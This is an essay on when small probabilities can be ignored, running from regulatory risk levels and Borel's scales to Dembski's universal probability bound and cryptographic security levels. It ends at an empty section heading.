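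The FAA calls a failure "extremely improbable" if nobody expects it to occur during the entire service life of all aircraft of one type. Whether a probability of 10^-9 per flight hour is low enough depends on how much those aircraft fly. Suppose 5,000 aircraft each fly 60,000 hours, for a total of 300 million hours. A failure condition exactly at the limit then has about a 26% chance of occurring at least once, so engineers can reasonably expect that it never will. But if the aircraft have a hundred such conditions, engineers should expect about thirty accidents.

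### The levels on a common scale

The agencies state these risks over different periods, so the table below converts them all to yearly risks, assuming a 70-year lifetime, a 45-year working life and a passenger who flies 100 hours a year.

| Level | Stated probability | Period | Approximate yearly risk | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mantel and Bryan | 1 in 100 million | Lifetime | 1 in 7 billion | Convention |
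| FDA | 1 in a million | Lifetime | 1 in 70 million | Convention |
| EPA, waste sites | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in a million | Lifetime | 1 in 700,000 to 1 in 70 million | Convention |
| OSHA | 1 in 1,000 | Working life | 1 in 45,000 | An example in a court opinion |
| HSE | 1 in a million | Year | 1 in a million | Convention, compared with everyday risks |
| NRC, accidents | 1 in 2 million | Year | 1 in 2 million | 0.1% of background risk |
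| Aviation | 1 in a billion per failure condition | Flight hour | 1 in 100,000 from all conditions together | Past accidents, divided by 100 |

The aviation figure is the smallest of the stated probabilities, but the yearly risk it allows for a passenger is higher than at any other level except OSHA's.

### Adler's case against de minimis levels

Adler asks whether any moral theory would recommend such levels to an official with unlimited time and intelligence. He argues that a theory based on human welfare would not. For any outcome O, such as a particular person getting cancer, the expected value of a policy A is

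V(A) = P(O) × V(A if O happens) + (1 − P(O)) × V(A if O does not happen)

As the probability of O falls, the first term contributes less and less, but it never drops out. An official who ignores it whenever P(O) is below 1 in a million will sometimes choose the worse policy. He has no reason to risk that if including the term takes no time or effort.

This argument assumes expected utility theory, so someone who thinks the theory fails at very small probabilities will not find it persuasive. But most regulators' levels are too high for that disagreement to matter. Monton would ignore only probabilities below 1 in 2 quadrillion, so he would give full weight to a 1 in a million risk of cancer.

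Adler also argues that a minimum probability does not help theories based on rights, such as a theory on which one person wrongs another only by exposing him to more than some minimum risk. He imagines someone who plays Russian roulette with another person for thrills, using a bomb that has a 1 in 10 million chance of exploding. If it explodes, the player has surely wronged the victim, however unlikely the explosion was. Yet few people would forbid Adler to drive, although he thinks his driving has at least a 1 in a million chance of killing both a pedestrian and himself. Unlike the game, driving has benefits, and a theory of rights needs to consider them.

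The only good defence Adler finds for ignoring small risks is that analysis takes time and money, so an agency may do better by dismissing them quickly and studying the others properly. This is a sensible reason to have a screening rule, but it doesn't favour one based on individual probabilities. Suppose that a full study of a chemical costs $1 million and that preventing a death is worth $6 million, the value in one of Adler's examples. If 10,000 people each run a 1 in a million lifetime risk, removing it would prevent an average of 0.01 deaths, worth $60,000, which is far less than the study would cost. If 100 million people run the same risk, removing it would prevent an average of 100 deaths, worth $600 million. An agency that wants to save effort should therefore screen by the expected number of deaths.

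Adler doubts that anyone knows how to choose the right shortcut. An official can't tell whether a full analysis is worth doing without knowing what it would recommend, and he can learn that only by doing it. This problem is less serious for an agency that deals with hundreds of similar chemicals, because it can fully analyse a sample of those it would normally dismiss and see how often it should have acted. It could then set a cutoff suited to those chemicals and its own budget, though that cutoff might not suit other cases.

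Another possible defence is that a fixed number keeps officials honest because, like a speed limit, it is easier to enforce than a general duty to take care. Adler replies that an agency's risk assessment is far harder to check than a car's speed. Since experts regularly dispute these assessments, an official who wants a particular answer can adjust the assumptions until the risk falls below the limit.

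### What these levels permit

If all 340 million Americans faced a 1 in a million yearly risk of death from a hazard, it would kill about 340 of them a year. In practice, the toll from a hazard at a de minimis level is usually much lower, because agencies tend to apply the level to the most exposed people. Still, if preventing a death is valued at $6 million, preventing 340 would be worth about $2 billion a year. A government that could do it for $50 million would have an excellent reason to act, even though the risk to each person is small.

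Even when a risk is below 1 in a million a year, British employers must take any further precaution that is reasonably practicable. The Health and Safety Executive does not expect to find many such precautions, and it concentrates on larger risks.

The design of some flood defences comes closer to ignoring an outcome entirely. The US Army Corps of Engineers has designed many levees to hold back the "100-year flood", which has a 1% chance of being exceeded in any year. According to Adler, the engineers design the levee as if a larger flood could not happen. Yet someone who lives behind it for thirty years has about a 26% chance of seeing one. Since a 1% annual risk is not effectively zero, the justification has to be that a higher levee would cost too much, which depends on what lies behind it.

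An agency can therefore have good reasons to leave a risk unregulated and still prefer that it did not exist. If a baker could remove a 1 in 10 million cancer risk from bread at no cost, the FDA would have good reason to welcome the change, but someone who set all probabilities below 1 in a million to zero would see no benefit in it.

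## Borel's scales: counting the chances an event has to occur

An aircraft designer can accept a one-in-a-billion chance of failure per flight hour only if the fleet does not fly too many hours. The French mathematician Émile Borel applied this reasoning to improbable events in general. He proposed four cutoffs, one each for a single person, the whole earth, the observable universe, and an imaginary universe vastly larger than ours.

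Shafer and Vovk trace the first three scales to a 1939 book in *The Sources of Kolmogorov's Grundbegriffe* (2006). Borel explained his scales to general readers in *Les probabilités et la vie* (1943), published in English as *Probabilities and Life* (1962). He started from what he called the single law of chance, that "events whose probability is sufficiently small never occur". The TalkOrigins Archive, a website about the dispute over evolution, quotes him admitting that this law is imprecise. A typist who knows no German and hits keys at random will not produce Goethe's complete works, but many other improbable events are harder to dismiss. Borel added that science demands more certainty than everyday life does.

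### The four scales

On the human scale, Borel's cutoff is one in a million. He took it from the risk of dying in a traffic accident in Paris before the Second World War. This must be a daily risk, because a yearly risk of one in a million would mean only three deaths a year in a city of three million people, while a daily risk of that size means about 1,100. Borel's cutoff is about a hundredth of Buffon's daily risk and almost exactly equal to Condorcet's weekly risk divided by seven.

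Parisians went out despite the traffic, and anyone who stayed indoors for years to avoid it would have lost far more than he gained. But the Parisians who went out presumably looked before crossing the road. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that people routinely prevent or insure against one-in-a-million risks. The example therefore has the same weakness as Condorcet's boat to Calais.

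Borel set the terrestrial cutoff at 10^-15 by dividing the human cutoff by a billion, a round figure for the world's population. If an event has a 10^-15 chance of happening to each of a billion people today, the chance that it happens to anyone is one in a million, the same as the risk one Parisian ran from traffic.

Borel set the cosmic cutoff at 10^-50 when considering whether laws such as Newton's could prove wrong. He put the number of observable stars at 10^9 and the number of observations people could make of them at 10^20. Multiplying these gives 10^29 occasions, so an event with a probability of 10^-50 on each would almost certainly never occur.

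This is an odd way to judge a law of physics. Newton's law fails for the orbit of Mercury every time someone measures the orbit accurately enough, as astronomers had found in the nineteenth century, not just on one observation in 10^50. The cosmic cutoff makes more sense for events that have a separate, known chance of happening on each occasion.

Creationists have nevertheless cited 10^-50 as "Borel's law" to argue that life could not have arisen without a designer. According to TalkOrigins, Borel declined to calculate that probability in a later book, *Probability and Certainty*, because organisms evolve, and crystals form, through properties of matter that make some arrangements far more likely than others. His count of occasions would also be wrong for chemical reactions. The oceans hold about 5 × 10^46 water molecules, and each collides with others more than a trillion times a second.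 A reaction with a probability of 10^-50 per collision would happen more than 10^15 times a year. Later writers tried to avoid this problem by counting every event in the universe.

Borel's supercosmic scale covered events like a mixture of oxygen and nitrogen separating by chance, with all the nitrogen in the top half of the container. With n molecules, the probability is about 2^-n. To show how small this is, he imagined a second universe containing as many copies of ours as ours has atoms, then a third built from copies of the second, and so on up to the millionth. He lengthened the time available in the same way, starting from a billion years.

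TalkOrigins prints the resulting cutoff as 10 to the power −(10^-10). That number is almost exactly 1, so it must be a misprint, most likely for 10^-(10^10), or one divided by a 1 with ten billion zeros. The arithmetic fits this correction. If our universe has 10^80 atoms, the millionth universe has 10^80,000,000, and it lasts for 10^9,000,000 years. The product of these two numbers has about 89 million digits, far fewer than ten billion. For a litre of gas, the probability of separation is smaller still, one divided by a number with about 8 × 10^21 digits.

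The number 10^-1000 is also sometimes called supercosmic. It comes from a 1930 note by Borel, parts of which Fabrice Pautot translated in *Has a discrete/quantum theory of probability based on the Cournot-Borel principle* (2017). Pautot supplied the label. In the passages he translates, Borel calls probabilities below 10^-1000 "universally negligible" and applies the cutoff to our own universe. By 1939 Borel was using 10^-50 on the cosmic scale, which is larger by a factor of 10^950.

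### Whether the numbers leave any margin

Suppose an event has a probability p on each of N independent occasions. The chance that it fails to happen on all of them is (1 − p)^N, so the chance that it happens at least once is

1 − (1 − p)^N ≈ Np, when Np is small

This chance is about 1% at Np = 0.01, 63% at Np = 1, and 95% at Np = 3. Even if the occasions are not independent, it never exceeds Np. Whether a probability is negligible in Borel's sense therefore depends on the number of occasions.

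A billion people with a million occasions each have 10^15 occasions between them. An event at Borel's terrestrial cutoff then has a 63% chance of happening to somebody. How soon they reach that total depends on how often the occasion arises:

| Occasions for each person | Time for a billion people to have 10^15 |
|---|---|
| One a day | 2,700 years |
| One an hour | 114 years |
| One a minute | 1.9 years |
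| One a second | 12 days |

Borel's terrestrial cutoff at first leaves a good margin for something that can happen to each person once a day. Over 80 years, the chance that it happens to anyone in a population of a billion is about 3%, and in today's population of about eight billion it is about 21%. If it could happen to each person every second, one occurrence would be expected among a billion people in less than two weeks. The human cutoff has a similar limitation, since a daily risk of one in a million also adds up to about 3% over 80 years. Borel chose numbers far below what his own counts required only on the cosmic and supercosmic scales. On the cosmic scale, the expected number of occurrences is 10^29 × 10^-50, or 10^-21.

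Someone who wants a definite margin can start with a probability budget, as aircraft designers do, and divide it by N. With N = 10^15 occasions and a budget of 1%, the cutoff is 10^-17. With a budget of one in a million, it is 10^-21. Borel's method improves on Buffon's because people can check a count of occasions, at least roughly, but it does not determine how large the budget should be.

### Predicting that an event will not happen

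On the human scale, Borel can only have meant that a person should disregard the risk. A one-in-a-million daily risk of dying in traffic still meant about three deaths a day in Paris, so he could hardly have claimed that such accidents never occur. On the terrestrial scale and those with even smaller cutoffs, he was predicting that nobody will ever see the event.

Shafer and Vovk distinguish two forms of this prediction, which philosophers and mathematicians often call Cournot's principle. In the weak form, an event with a very small probability happens very rarely over many trials. In the strong form, which Borel held, such an event will not happen on a particular trial if someone singles it out in advance. *Impugning Randomness, Convincingly* (2016) words the principle more cautiously, as a "practical certainty" that an event with very small probability will not happen.

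Borel wanted the strong form because he needed it to get from theorems about probability to claims about actual events. Mathematicians can prove that the chance of getting fewer than 4,500 or more than 5,500 heads in 10,000 tosses of a fair coin is less than 1 in 10^21. They cannot prove that the number of heads will be between those limits, so to claim that it will, they have to disregard the remaining probability. Drezet (2021), in *Collapse of the many-worlds interpretation*, likewise argues that the law of large numbers, the theorem behind this example, cannot be understood without a notion of negligible probability.

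Borel stated the claim more strongly in some works than in others. In a lecture published as *Le calcul des probabilités et les sciences exactes* (1929), he compared the physicist James Jeans's example of water turning to ice when put on a fire to millions of monkeys typing at random and reproducing every book in the world's libraries. He wrote that nobody can call such a thing strictly impossible, but that mathematicians must act as if it were. In the 1930 note he went further, writing that for a scientist, events with a probability below 10^-1000 are "absolutely impossible", and that only a metaphysician might care that their probability is not really zero.

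Taken literally, that is false for the same reason as with a shuffled pack of cards. Whatever sequence 3,400 coin tosses produce, its probability before the tosses was less than 10^-1000. Even for an event specified in advance, "will almost certainly not happen" would be more accurate than "impossible".

Finkelstein, Kosheleva and colleagues, in *To Properly Reflect Physicists' Reasoning about Randomness, We Also Need a Maxitive*, take up another remedy, which they credit to the Russian mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov. The cutoff should depend on how complex the event is. A hundred heads in a row is easy to describe, so a physicist can rule it out at a fairly high probability. A typical sequence of a hundred tosses has no description much shorter than the sequence itself, so its cutoff should be much lower. On their version, an event E is possible only if

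p(E) / c(E) > p₀

where c(E) is the complexity of the event and p₀ is a fixed threshold. They prove that this is consistent for every threshold only if the ratio for a combined event equals the largest ratio among its parts. They also prove that no single measure of complexity works for all probability distributions, even with just one threshold.

This makes their approach very different from Borel's. If the ratio rules out an event on each occasion, it also rules it out over all of them together, however many there are. Finkelstein and colleagues find this attractive because physicists believe that someone who plays a lottery for millions of years will eventually win, but that nobody will ever float into the air because all his molecules happen to move upwards at once. On Borel's approach, the two cases differ only in how many occasions they would take. I think Borel is right, because the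 laws of motion allow a man to float this way, though he would have to wait far longer than the universe is likely to last.

### Sotala's lifetime rule

The writer Kaj Sotala, in *Probabilities Small Enough To Ignore*, proposed counting the chances an event has to occur in one person's life. He starts from the fact that the long-run case for maximizing expected utility fails for very rare prizes. Suppose a mugger promises 10^100 happy lives and his victim thinks he has a 10^-21 chance of delivering. Even if she could accept such an offer every second for 60 years, about 1.9 billion times, she would have a 99.9999999998% chance of never gaining anything.

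Sotala therefore suggested ignoring an outcome if a person should expect it less than once in her lifetime:

(number of such deals in a lifetime) × p < 1

If an event has one chance to occur each day for 80 years, the cutoff is about 1 in 29,000. For someone who plays the St. Petersburg game once a day, this cutoff makes each game worth 14, compared with 13 under Buffon's cutoff.

In one of Sotala's examples, an agent has 1,000 units of time. Action A takes one unit, pays off a third of the time and has an expected utility of 2. Action C takes five units, pays off once in a hundred times and has an expected utility of 20. Action B has an unimaginably large expected utility but pays off once in 10^14 times. The agent can expect C to pay off twice, so C counts in full and is worth 4,000, compared with 2,000 for A, while B is valued at zero. If the agent had only 499 units of time, C would pay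 off 0.998 times on average, so she would have to value it at zero too and choose A. C would still have twice A's expected utility per unit of time.

One of Sotala's readers raised the same problem about a disaster that occurs about every 80 years. Someone with an 80-year life would ignore it if it came every 80.01 years, but would devote her life to preventing it if it came every 79.99 years and was bad enough. Another reader replied that people do not know how long they will live, so their concern should fade gradually as the event becomes rarer. A third had thought of reducing the weight smoothly, from full weight at one expected occurrence to none at 0.01, but realized that for an enormous loss this would only move the jump from one disaster in 80 years to one in 8,000.

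### Dangers that need to happen only once

A more serious objection is that a person can die only once. Suppose a danger has a 1 in 30,000 chance of killing her each day. She should expect it less than once in 80 years, so under the rule she ignores it, yet it has about a 62% chance of killing her in that time. The long-run argument is about whether repeated gains will average out, so it doesn't justify neglecting a loss that would end the series.

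Sotala saw that the rule would lead people not to wear seat belts. He proposed replacing the 1 with a smaller number that reflects the person's aversion to risk. If she ignores only events she expects to happen fewer than 0.001 times in her life, her cutoff for a daily danger becomes 1 in 29 million, and any danger she ignores has at most a 0.1% chance of killing her over her lifetime. Sotala admitted that he did not know how to choose this number. One critic complained that picking it to suit our intuitions means deciding by fiat when to stop worrying.

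The same critic imagined someone whose poor diet adds a one-in-a-million risk of each of a million diseases. As with the pandemic risk split into hours, she ignores every risk if she considers them one by one, despite a 63% chance of getting at least one disease. A defender answered that the rule adds together all deals with the same probability. That works in this example, but the defender admitted that grouping only risks with exactly the same probability makes little sense. If the risks differed slightly, she would again ignore each one.

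The critic also offered to run an "inverse lottery" for anyone who follows the rule. Ten thousand people each take a ticket, and one of them, chosen at random, has to pay $20,000 while the others receive $1 each. The organizer makes $10,001. Someone who takes one ticket a year for 80 years can expect to lose 0.008 times, so under Sotala's rule she ignores the possible loss, counts only the $1 gain, and keeps playing.

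A defender of the rule tried to justify the cutoff by setting it where ignoring rarer outcomes gives a person the best median life, the one in the middle if all her possible lives were ranked from worst to best. Small everyday risks add up and affect that life, but the mugger practically never keeps the promise, so she should refuse the mugger without ignoring every small danger. But only about one American in a hundred dies in a car crash, so the median life may well contain no serious crash. Someone who cared only about that life could reasonably leave her seat belt off, unless she considered the seat belt together with many other precautions.

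### Gains that arrive after a lifetime

The rule also gives poor advice to people who care about what happens after they die. Suppose 10,000 researchers each try one possible cure a month for 40 years, and each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of success. Each researcher has about a 0.05% chance of ever succeeding, so under the rule none of them should try. Yet if they all do, there is about a 99% chance that at least one of them finds a cure.

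Sotala anticipated this objection, observing that a gamble unlikely to pay off for one person may still be a good strategy for her genes, because someone else who carries them might win. He left open whether to count the occasions in one life or in the life of the whole species, and one reader suggested using the remaining usable life of the universe. The choice makes an enormous difference to the cutoff. If about 100 billion people have ever lived, for an average of 10,000 days each, humanity has had 10^15 days of life. With one occasion per person per day, Sotala's rule then gives the same number as Borel's terrestrial scale. Pascal, who gives the mugger a 10^-16 chance of delivering, would still keep his wallet, unless he also counted enough future people to make the total ten times larger.

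## Bounds from the physical limits of the universe

Borel and Sotala had to decide whose occasions to count, and the more they counted, the smaller the cutoff became. A universal probability bound is meant to avoid that decision. It is one divided by an estimate of the largest number of events that the observable universe could have contained.

### Dembski's count

In *The Design Inference* (1998), Dembski leads up to his bound with a story about scientific journals. Alice edits a psychology journal and wants to avoid publishing even one result that is due to chance. She expects at most 600 researchers to perform 20 experiments each per year for 100 years, or 1.2 million experiments in all. To have a better than even chance of never being fooled, she must reject any result that chance alone would produce with a probability above about 1 in 1.7 million. Bob reads 200 journals, so the same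 calculation gives him a cutoff of about 1 in a billion. Cathy reads from all 30,000 of the world's scientific journals and allows for computer experiments that take a minute each, so she needs a cutoff of about 1 in 7 × 10^15.

This process has to end somewhere, because the universe has room for only so many people, computers or other beings that can pick out an event and match it to a pattern. Dembski calls each such act a specification. It involves at least one elementary particle and changes that particle's state, so he multiplies three limits:

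10^80 particles × 10^45 changes per second × 10^25 seconds = 10^150

The first number is an estimate for the observable universe. The second comes from the Planck time, about 5 × 10^-44 seconds, which he takes to be the shortest physically meaningful time. Its reciprocal is about 2 × 10^43 per second, so he rounded up generously. The third is his limit on how long the universe can last in roughly its present state. He calls it about a billion times the universe's age, but it is closer to 23 million times.

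Dembski's exact cutoff is half of 10^-150, which amounts to dividing a total probability of 1/2 among 10^150 specifications. A total of 1/2 is very lax, but his count of specifications is so high that this hardly matters. If each of the 100 billion people who have ever lived had specified an event whose probability equalled the cutoff every second for 10,000 days, the chance that any of those events happened would still be less than 1 in 10^130.

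The count must be of specifications, because combinations of events far outnumber single events. Dembski points out that a million coin tosses contain about 10^300,000 different sets of 500,000 tosses. Limiting changes of state to 10^150 therefore doesn't limit the number of combined events to 10^150.

### Lloyd's limit on computation

A particle needs a great deal of energy to change its state 10^45 times a second. Lloyd accounts for this in *Computational capacity of the universe* (2002) when he calculates how many elementary operations, such as changing a 0 to a 1, all the matter in the universe could have performed since the big bang if it had been a single computer.

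A computer can store a 0 or a 1 in the direction of an atomic nucleus's spin. A magnetic field can flip the spin, and the more energy the spin has in that field, the faster it flips. Quantum mechanics limits the speed of any such change. By the Margolus–Levitin theorem, a system with energy E needs at least a time of πħ/2E to reach a completely distinguishable state, where ħ is the reduced Planck constant. It can therefore perform at most 2E/πħ operations per second. Dividing the energy among parts working in parallel does not raise this limit, because each part works proportionally more slowly.

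Lloyd applies this limit to all the matter within our horizon, the region from which light has had time to reach us. If the matter has density ρ and the universe has age t, the volume is roughly c³t³, where c is the speed of light, and the energy per unit of volume is ρc². Multiplying the energy by the time available and dividing by ħ gives

number of operations ≈ ρc⁵t⁴/ħ ≈ 10^120

He ignores factors such as 2π, so the exponent could be off by one or two.

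Lloyd also calculates how many bits this computer could store. A system's capacity in bits is the base-2 logarithm of the number of distinguishable states it can be in. The computer's capacity would be greatest if all the matter turned into radiation, at about 10^90 bits. Gravity might raise the total to 10^120, but confirming this would require a complete quantum theory of gravity. The memory limit does not affect the probability bound, because a computer can erase one specification and write another.

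One divided by Lloyd's number of operations gives a cutoff of 10^-120, which is about 10^30 times larger than Dembski's. Most of the difference comes from Dembski's assumption that a particle could change state 10^45 times a second. By the Margolus–Levitin theorem, this would require as much energy as 40 tonnes of TNT, about 10^21 times the energy in the mass of a proton. Most of the rest comes from the extra time that Dembski allowed. He adopted Lloyd's figure in 2005. In 2009 Stephen Meyer, another advocate of intelligent design, kept Dembski's method but used numbers closer to the actual Planck time and age of the universe.

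The table compares these counts with Lloyd's high estimate for all the computers built by about 2001. The last column gives the value of the St. Petersburg game, with prizes of 2^k, if the cutoff is one divided by the count.

| Count | Calculation | Total | Value of the game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dembski | 10^80 particles × 10^45 per second × 10^25 seconds | 10^150 | 498 |
| Meyer | 10^80 particles × 10^43 per second × 10^17 seconds | 10^140 | 465 |
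| Lloyd, all matter | Energy within the horizon × age of the universe | 10^120 | 398 |
| Lloyd, actual computers | 10^9 computers × 10^14 operations per second × 10^8 seconds | 10^31 | 102 |

Lloyd counted only past operations, but people make decisions about the future. If the same matter kept computing for Dembski's 10^25 seconds, it could perform about 10^127 operations. Physics therefore narrows the choice of cutoff much more than Buffon's mortality tables did, but anyone using it still has to decide what to count and for how long.

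### Why someone has to specify the event

Like Borel's cutoffs, the bound cannot rule out every improbable outcome, because 500 coin tosses always produce a sequence whose probability is below Dembski's cutoff, and 399 tosses are enough for a cutoff of 10^-120. The bound can only apply to an outcome that someone wrote down beforehand or could have picked out without looking at the result.

Dembski, in *Specified Complexity Made Simple*, illustrates the second case with ten people who tell each other their birthdays. Any particular list of ten dates has a probability of about 1 in 4 × 10^25, and nobody finds an ordinary list surprising. If all ten people were born on 1 January, the probability is the same, but few would attribute it to chance. Dembski explains that this list has a very short description. His answer is close to Kolmogorov's suggestion, which Finkelstein and colleagues took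 up, that the cutoff should depend on how complex the event is.

The 1998 derivation has a problem with patterns that people notice afterwards, because it counts only the specifications that someone actually makes. A guest who remarks on ten birthdays on 1 January has made one specification, but he would have been just as struck by ten birthdays on Christmas Day or on ten consecutive dates. The chance that something will strike him depends on all the patterns he would have remarked on, including those that never came up.

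Dembski's 2005 version allows for this by dividing the cutoff by the number of patterns that are at least as easy to describe. He applied it to the bacterial flagellum, a rotating filament that some bacteria use to swim. His description combined four concepts from a vocabulary of 100,000, so he allowed for 10^20 patterns, which lowered the cutoff from about 10^-120 to about 10^-140. This is an improvement, but the result now depends on the size of the vocabulary and on what counts as a single concept.

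### The argument against evolution

Dembski wanted the bound so he could argue that some features of living things were designed. He first asks whether the laws of nature make an event likely. If not, he asks whether chance could explain it. If the event matches a specified pattern and its probability is below the bound, he rules out chance and infers design. People often reason this way, for example when they accuse a card player who keeps dealing himself royal flushes of cheating.

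According to Beliefnet, a website about religion, Dembski calculated a probability of 10^-1170 that a flagellum would assemble by chance. He multiplied the probabilities that its parts would originate by chance, come together in the same region of the cell, and join in the right order. If this probability were correct, the choice between a bound of 10^-120 and one of 10^-150 would make no difference, because even 10^150 attempts would almost certainly all fail.

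The main reply is that evolution assembles a flagellum through many small changes, not in one attempt. Natural selection preserves changes that help an organism survive or reproduce, and later changes build on them. Suppose someone wants 500 coins to show heads. If he throws them all at once, his chance is 2^-500, which is below Dembski's cutoff. Suppose instead that he throws them once and then repeatedly picks a coin at random, turns it over, and turns it back if that reduced the number of heads. He will succeed after about 3,000 picks on average.

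The task is easier with coins than in nature, since every extra head is progress towards a fixed goal. Evolution can build a flagellum gradually only if the intermediate stages are useful, though not necessarily for swimming. Bacteria do use a similar set of proteins to inject toxins into other cells. Beliefnet reports that the biologist Ken Miller criticized Dembski's calculation for leaving out important considerations.

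Dembski knew of this reply. In his 1998 book he acknowledged that the biologist Richard Dawkins accepts arguments from small probabilities in general, but thinks Darwin's theory makes the development of life probable enough. By 2005 Dembski agreed that the relevant probability must take Darwinian processes into account. He admitted that nobody had yet calculated it precisely, but thought the first estimates favoured him. Without that calculation, there is no probability to compare with the bound, so the argument cannot be completed.

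Devine, in *An Algorithmic Information Theory Challenge to Intelligent Design*, also objects that Dembski eliminates natural explanations before he considers chance. Devine would replace the whole procedure with a standard test for randomness, which looks for regularities that a random process would almost never produce. An outcome that fails the test can still have a natural cause. The atoms in a salt crystal, for example, are arranged far too regularly to be random, but the arrangement forms naturally.

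### Events beyond the horizon

All these counts leave out anything too far away for its light to have reached us. Dembski defends this by criticizing what he calls the inflationary fallacy, which is to assume that other universes exist when the only reason to think so is that they would make an improbable event less surprising. He compares this to hearing that someone won a lottery in which each ticket had a minute chance, and concluding that the organizers must have sold a huge number of tickets. They may instead have rigged the draw.

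This is a fair warning, but cosmologists have other reasons to think space continues beyond the horizon. Lloyd says many accept inflation, a very brief period of extremely rapid expansion, because it explains why the night sky looks much the same in every direction. Inflation would also have left regions that no signal can travel between. The horizon marks only how far we can see now, and more galaxies come into view as the universe ages.

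Dembski also fears that if enough other worlds exist, we could no longer rule out that Shakespeare was an imbecile who strung together apt phrases by luck. I don't think this follows. However large the universe is, people who write like Shakespeare through talent will vastly outnumber those who do so by luck. For the same reason, a gambler who wants to know whether his own coin will land heads 500 times in a row can ignore the size of the universe.

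The origin of life is different, because lifeless regions have no observers. If life begins in only one region in a trillion, everyone who asks about its origin lives in one of those regions. In that case the number of regions matters, and nobody can learn it by counting the particles in ours.

### Using the bound to make decisions

Dembski designed his cutoff for explaining events that have already happened. Someone might still use it in Nicolausian discounting by setting any probability below 10^-150 or 10^-120 to zero. For physical events with known chances, this would at least rest on a sound prediction that the event won't happen. If someone names a sequence of 500 tosses in advance, nobody in the observable universe should expect a fair coin to produce it. But that prediction alone does not show that a chance to win a prize for that sequence is worth exactly nothing.

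Pascal's mugger is a harder case because his promise meets Dembski's condition of specifying an event in advance. Pascal doubts that the man has magic powers, which he either has or doesn't, so Pascal's credence in the promise doesn't depend on the number of particles in the universe. If astronomers found that they had underestimated that number by a factor of a thousand, Pascal would have no reason to trust the mugger more or less.

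Pascal could try to base his credence on how often such promises have come true. A traditional rule from the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace gives a probability of 1/(n + 2) for a success after n failures and no successes. If each of the 100 billion people who have ever lived had heard 10,000 such promises, and every one had been broken, Pascal's credence under this rule would be about 1 in 10^15. To bring it down to Dembski's cutoff, he would need a record of about 10^150 broken promises, which by Dembski's count is about as many as the universe could contain. Pascal may have better evidence, such as the success of physics in explaining the world without magic, but he would then have to be sure, to within 1 part in 10^150, that physics excludes what the mugger claims.

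The cutoff gives little protection even to an agent who can form such small credences. If Pascal's credence in the promise is 10^-100, he still hands his wallet to a mugger who offers more than 10^100 happy days. In the devil's series of trades, an agent with a cutoff of 10^-120 accepts about 276,000 trades, and one with a cutoff of 10^-150 accepts about 345,000, compared with 9,205 under a cutoff of 1 in 10,000.

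## Cryptography: probabilities made small by design

Cryptographers, who design ciphers and digital signatures, can choose how improbable a successful attack is, whereas Pascal cannot make the mugger's promise less probable. If a computer generates a secret key of 128 random bits, a single guess finds it with probability 2^-128, and one more bit would halve that probability. Cryptographers call a small enough probability "negligible", a word they use in two senses.

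### Negligible functions

In theoretical work the word applies to a function. Let n be the security parameter, the number by which a designer sets how improbable a successful attack is, such as the length of a key in bits. Let f(n) be an attacker's probability of success. The function f is negligible if, for every positive c, there is some n₀ such that

f(n) < 1/n^c for all n ≥ n₀

University of Toronto's *Lecture 1* gives 2^-n as an example of a negligible function. The function 1/n² is not negligible, because it is larger than 1/n³ for every n above 1.

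Theorists count an attack as practical if its running time grows no faster than some power of n. If each attempt has the same negligible probability of success, an attacker limited to such a running time still has a negligible chance overall. This makes the definition convenient for proofs, but the definition does not set a numerical cutoff. For example, 2^-n is negligible and n^-10 is not, but at n = 50 2^-n is about 8.9 × 10^-16 and n^-10 is about 1.0 × 10^-17, which is 87 times smaller. Only from n = 59 onwards is 2^-n smaller.

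A system could even be useless at every practical key size and still meet the definition. Suppose an attacker always breaks keys shorter than a million bits, but breaks longer keys with probability 2^-n, where n is the key length in bits. The attacker's chance of success is still a negligible function of n.

### Security levels in bits

Anyone who builds a system has to choose a particular n. Galbraith, in *Security levels in cryptography*, gives a definition that he considers folklore. A problem has λ-bit security if every attacker who runs for time t and succeeds with probability ε satisfies

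t/ε ≥ 2^λ

The attacker's chance of success is therefore at most t/2^λ. With 128-bit security, an attacker who performs 2^60 operations succeeds with a probability of at most 2^-68, or about 1 in 3 × 10^20. Like the aviation limit per flight hour, the security level limits the risk per operation, so the total risk depends on how many operations the attacker performs.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sets the levels for federal agencies, and many companies follow them. AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data, takes keys of 128, 192 or 256 bits.

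| Level | Decimal value | Typical use | Who set it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^-40 | 9.1 × 10^-13 | Chance that a cheat escapes detection in one run of a joint computation | Custom among researchers |
| 2^-80 | 8.3 × 10^-25 | Chance that one guess finds a key, at the former US minimum | NIST |
| 2^-112 | 1.9 × 10^-34 | The same, at the current US minimum | NIST |
| 2^-128 | 2.9 × 10^-39 | The same, for AES with its shortest key | NIST, in its 1997 call for designs |

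A 40-bit key would be worthless because a fast computer can try every possibility, but researchers use 2^-40 as a cutoff where an attacker cannot keep guessing in private. Suppose two companies want to count the customers they share without showing each other their lists. A company that cheats has a 2^-40 chance of escaping detection in each run, and a faster computer does not improve that chance. Even if it cheated once a second for a century, its chance of ever succeeding would be about 0.3%.

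### Counting an attacker's guesses

Each guess at a secret key is an occasion, and the number of guesses depends on the attacker's computers. An attacker who makes 10^18 guesses a second makes about 3 × 10^25 in a year, which gives him a probability of about 10^-13 of finding a 128-bit key. He would find an 80-bit key within two weeks. The cryptographer Daniel Bernstein (2015) points out that a search for an AES-128 key takes about 2^127 trials on average. At this speed, that would take about five trillion years.

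That speed is plausible, since the world's Bitcoin miners together passed 10^21 computations a second in 2025, though they compute a different function. An attacker who could test keys that fast would find an 80-bit key in about twenty minutes, but would have only a 1 in 10 billion chance of finding a 128-bit key within a year.

A designer can use this reasoning to calculate the key length she needs for a given limit on the probability of a successful guess. If she wants at most a one-in-a-million chance that someone making 10^18 guesses a second finds the key within 30 years, she needs 110 bits. She has to choose the limit herself, but she can calculate exactly how many more bits a stricter one requires. Lowering it to one in a billion takes ten more.

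An attacker's chance of success also depends on how many keys would be useful to find. Suppose a billion people encrypt messages that begin with the same known text, each with a different AES-128 key. The attacker can encrypt that text with a guessed key and compare the result with all billion messages. After a year at 10^18 guesses a second, the attacker has about a 1 in 11,000 chance of finding somebody's key. Since 2005 Bernstein has disputed NIST's claim that AES-128 is about as strong as a common public-key system with 256-bit keys, because an attacker can use the same guesses against many AES keys at once.

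### Boiling lakes

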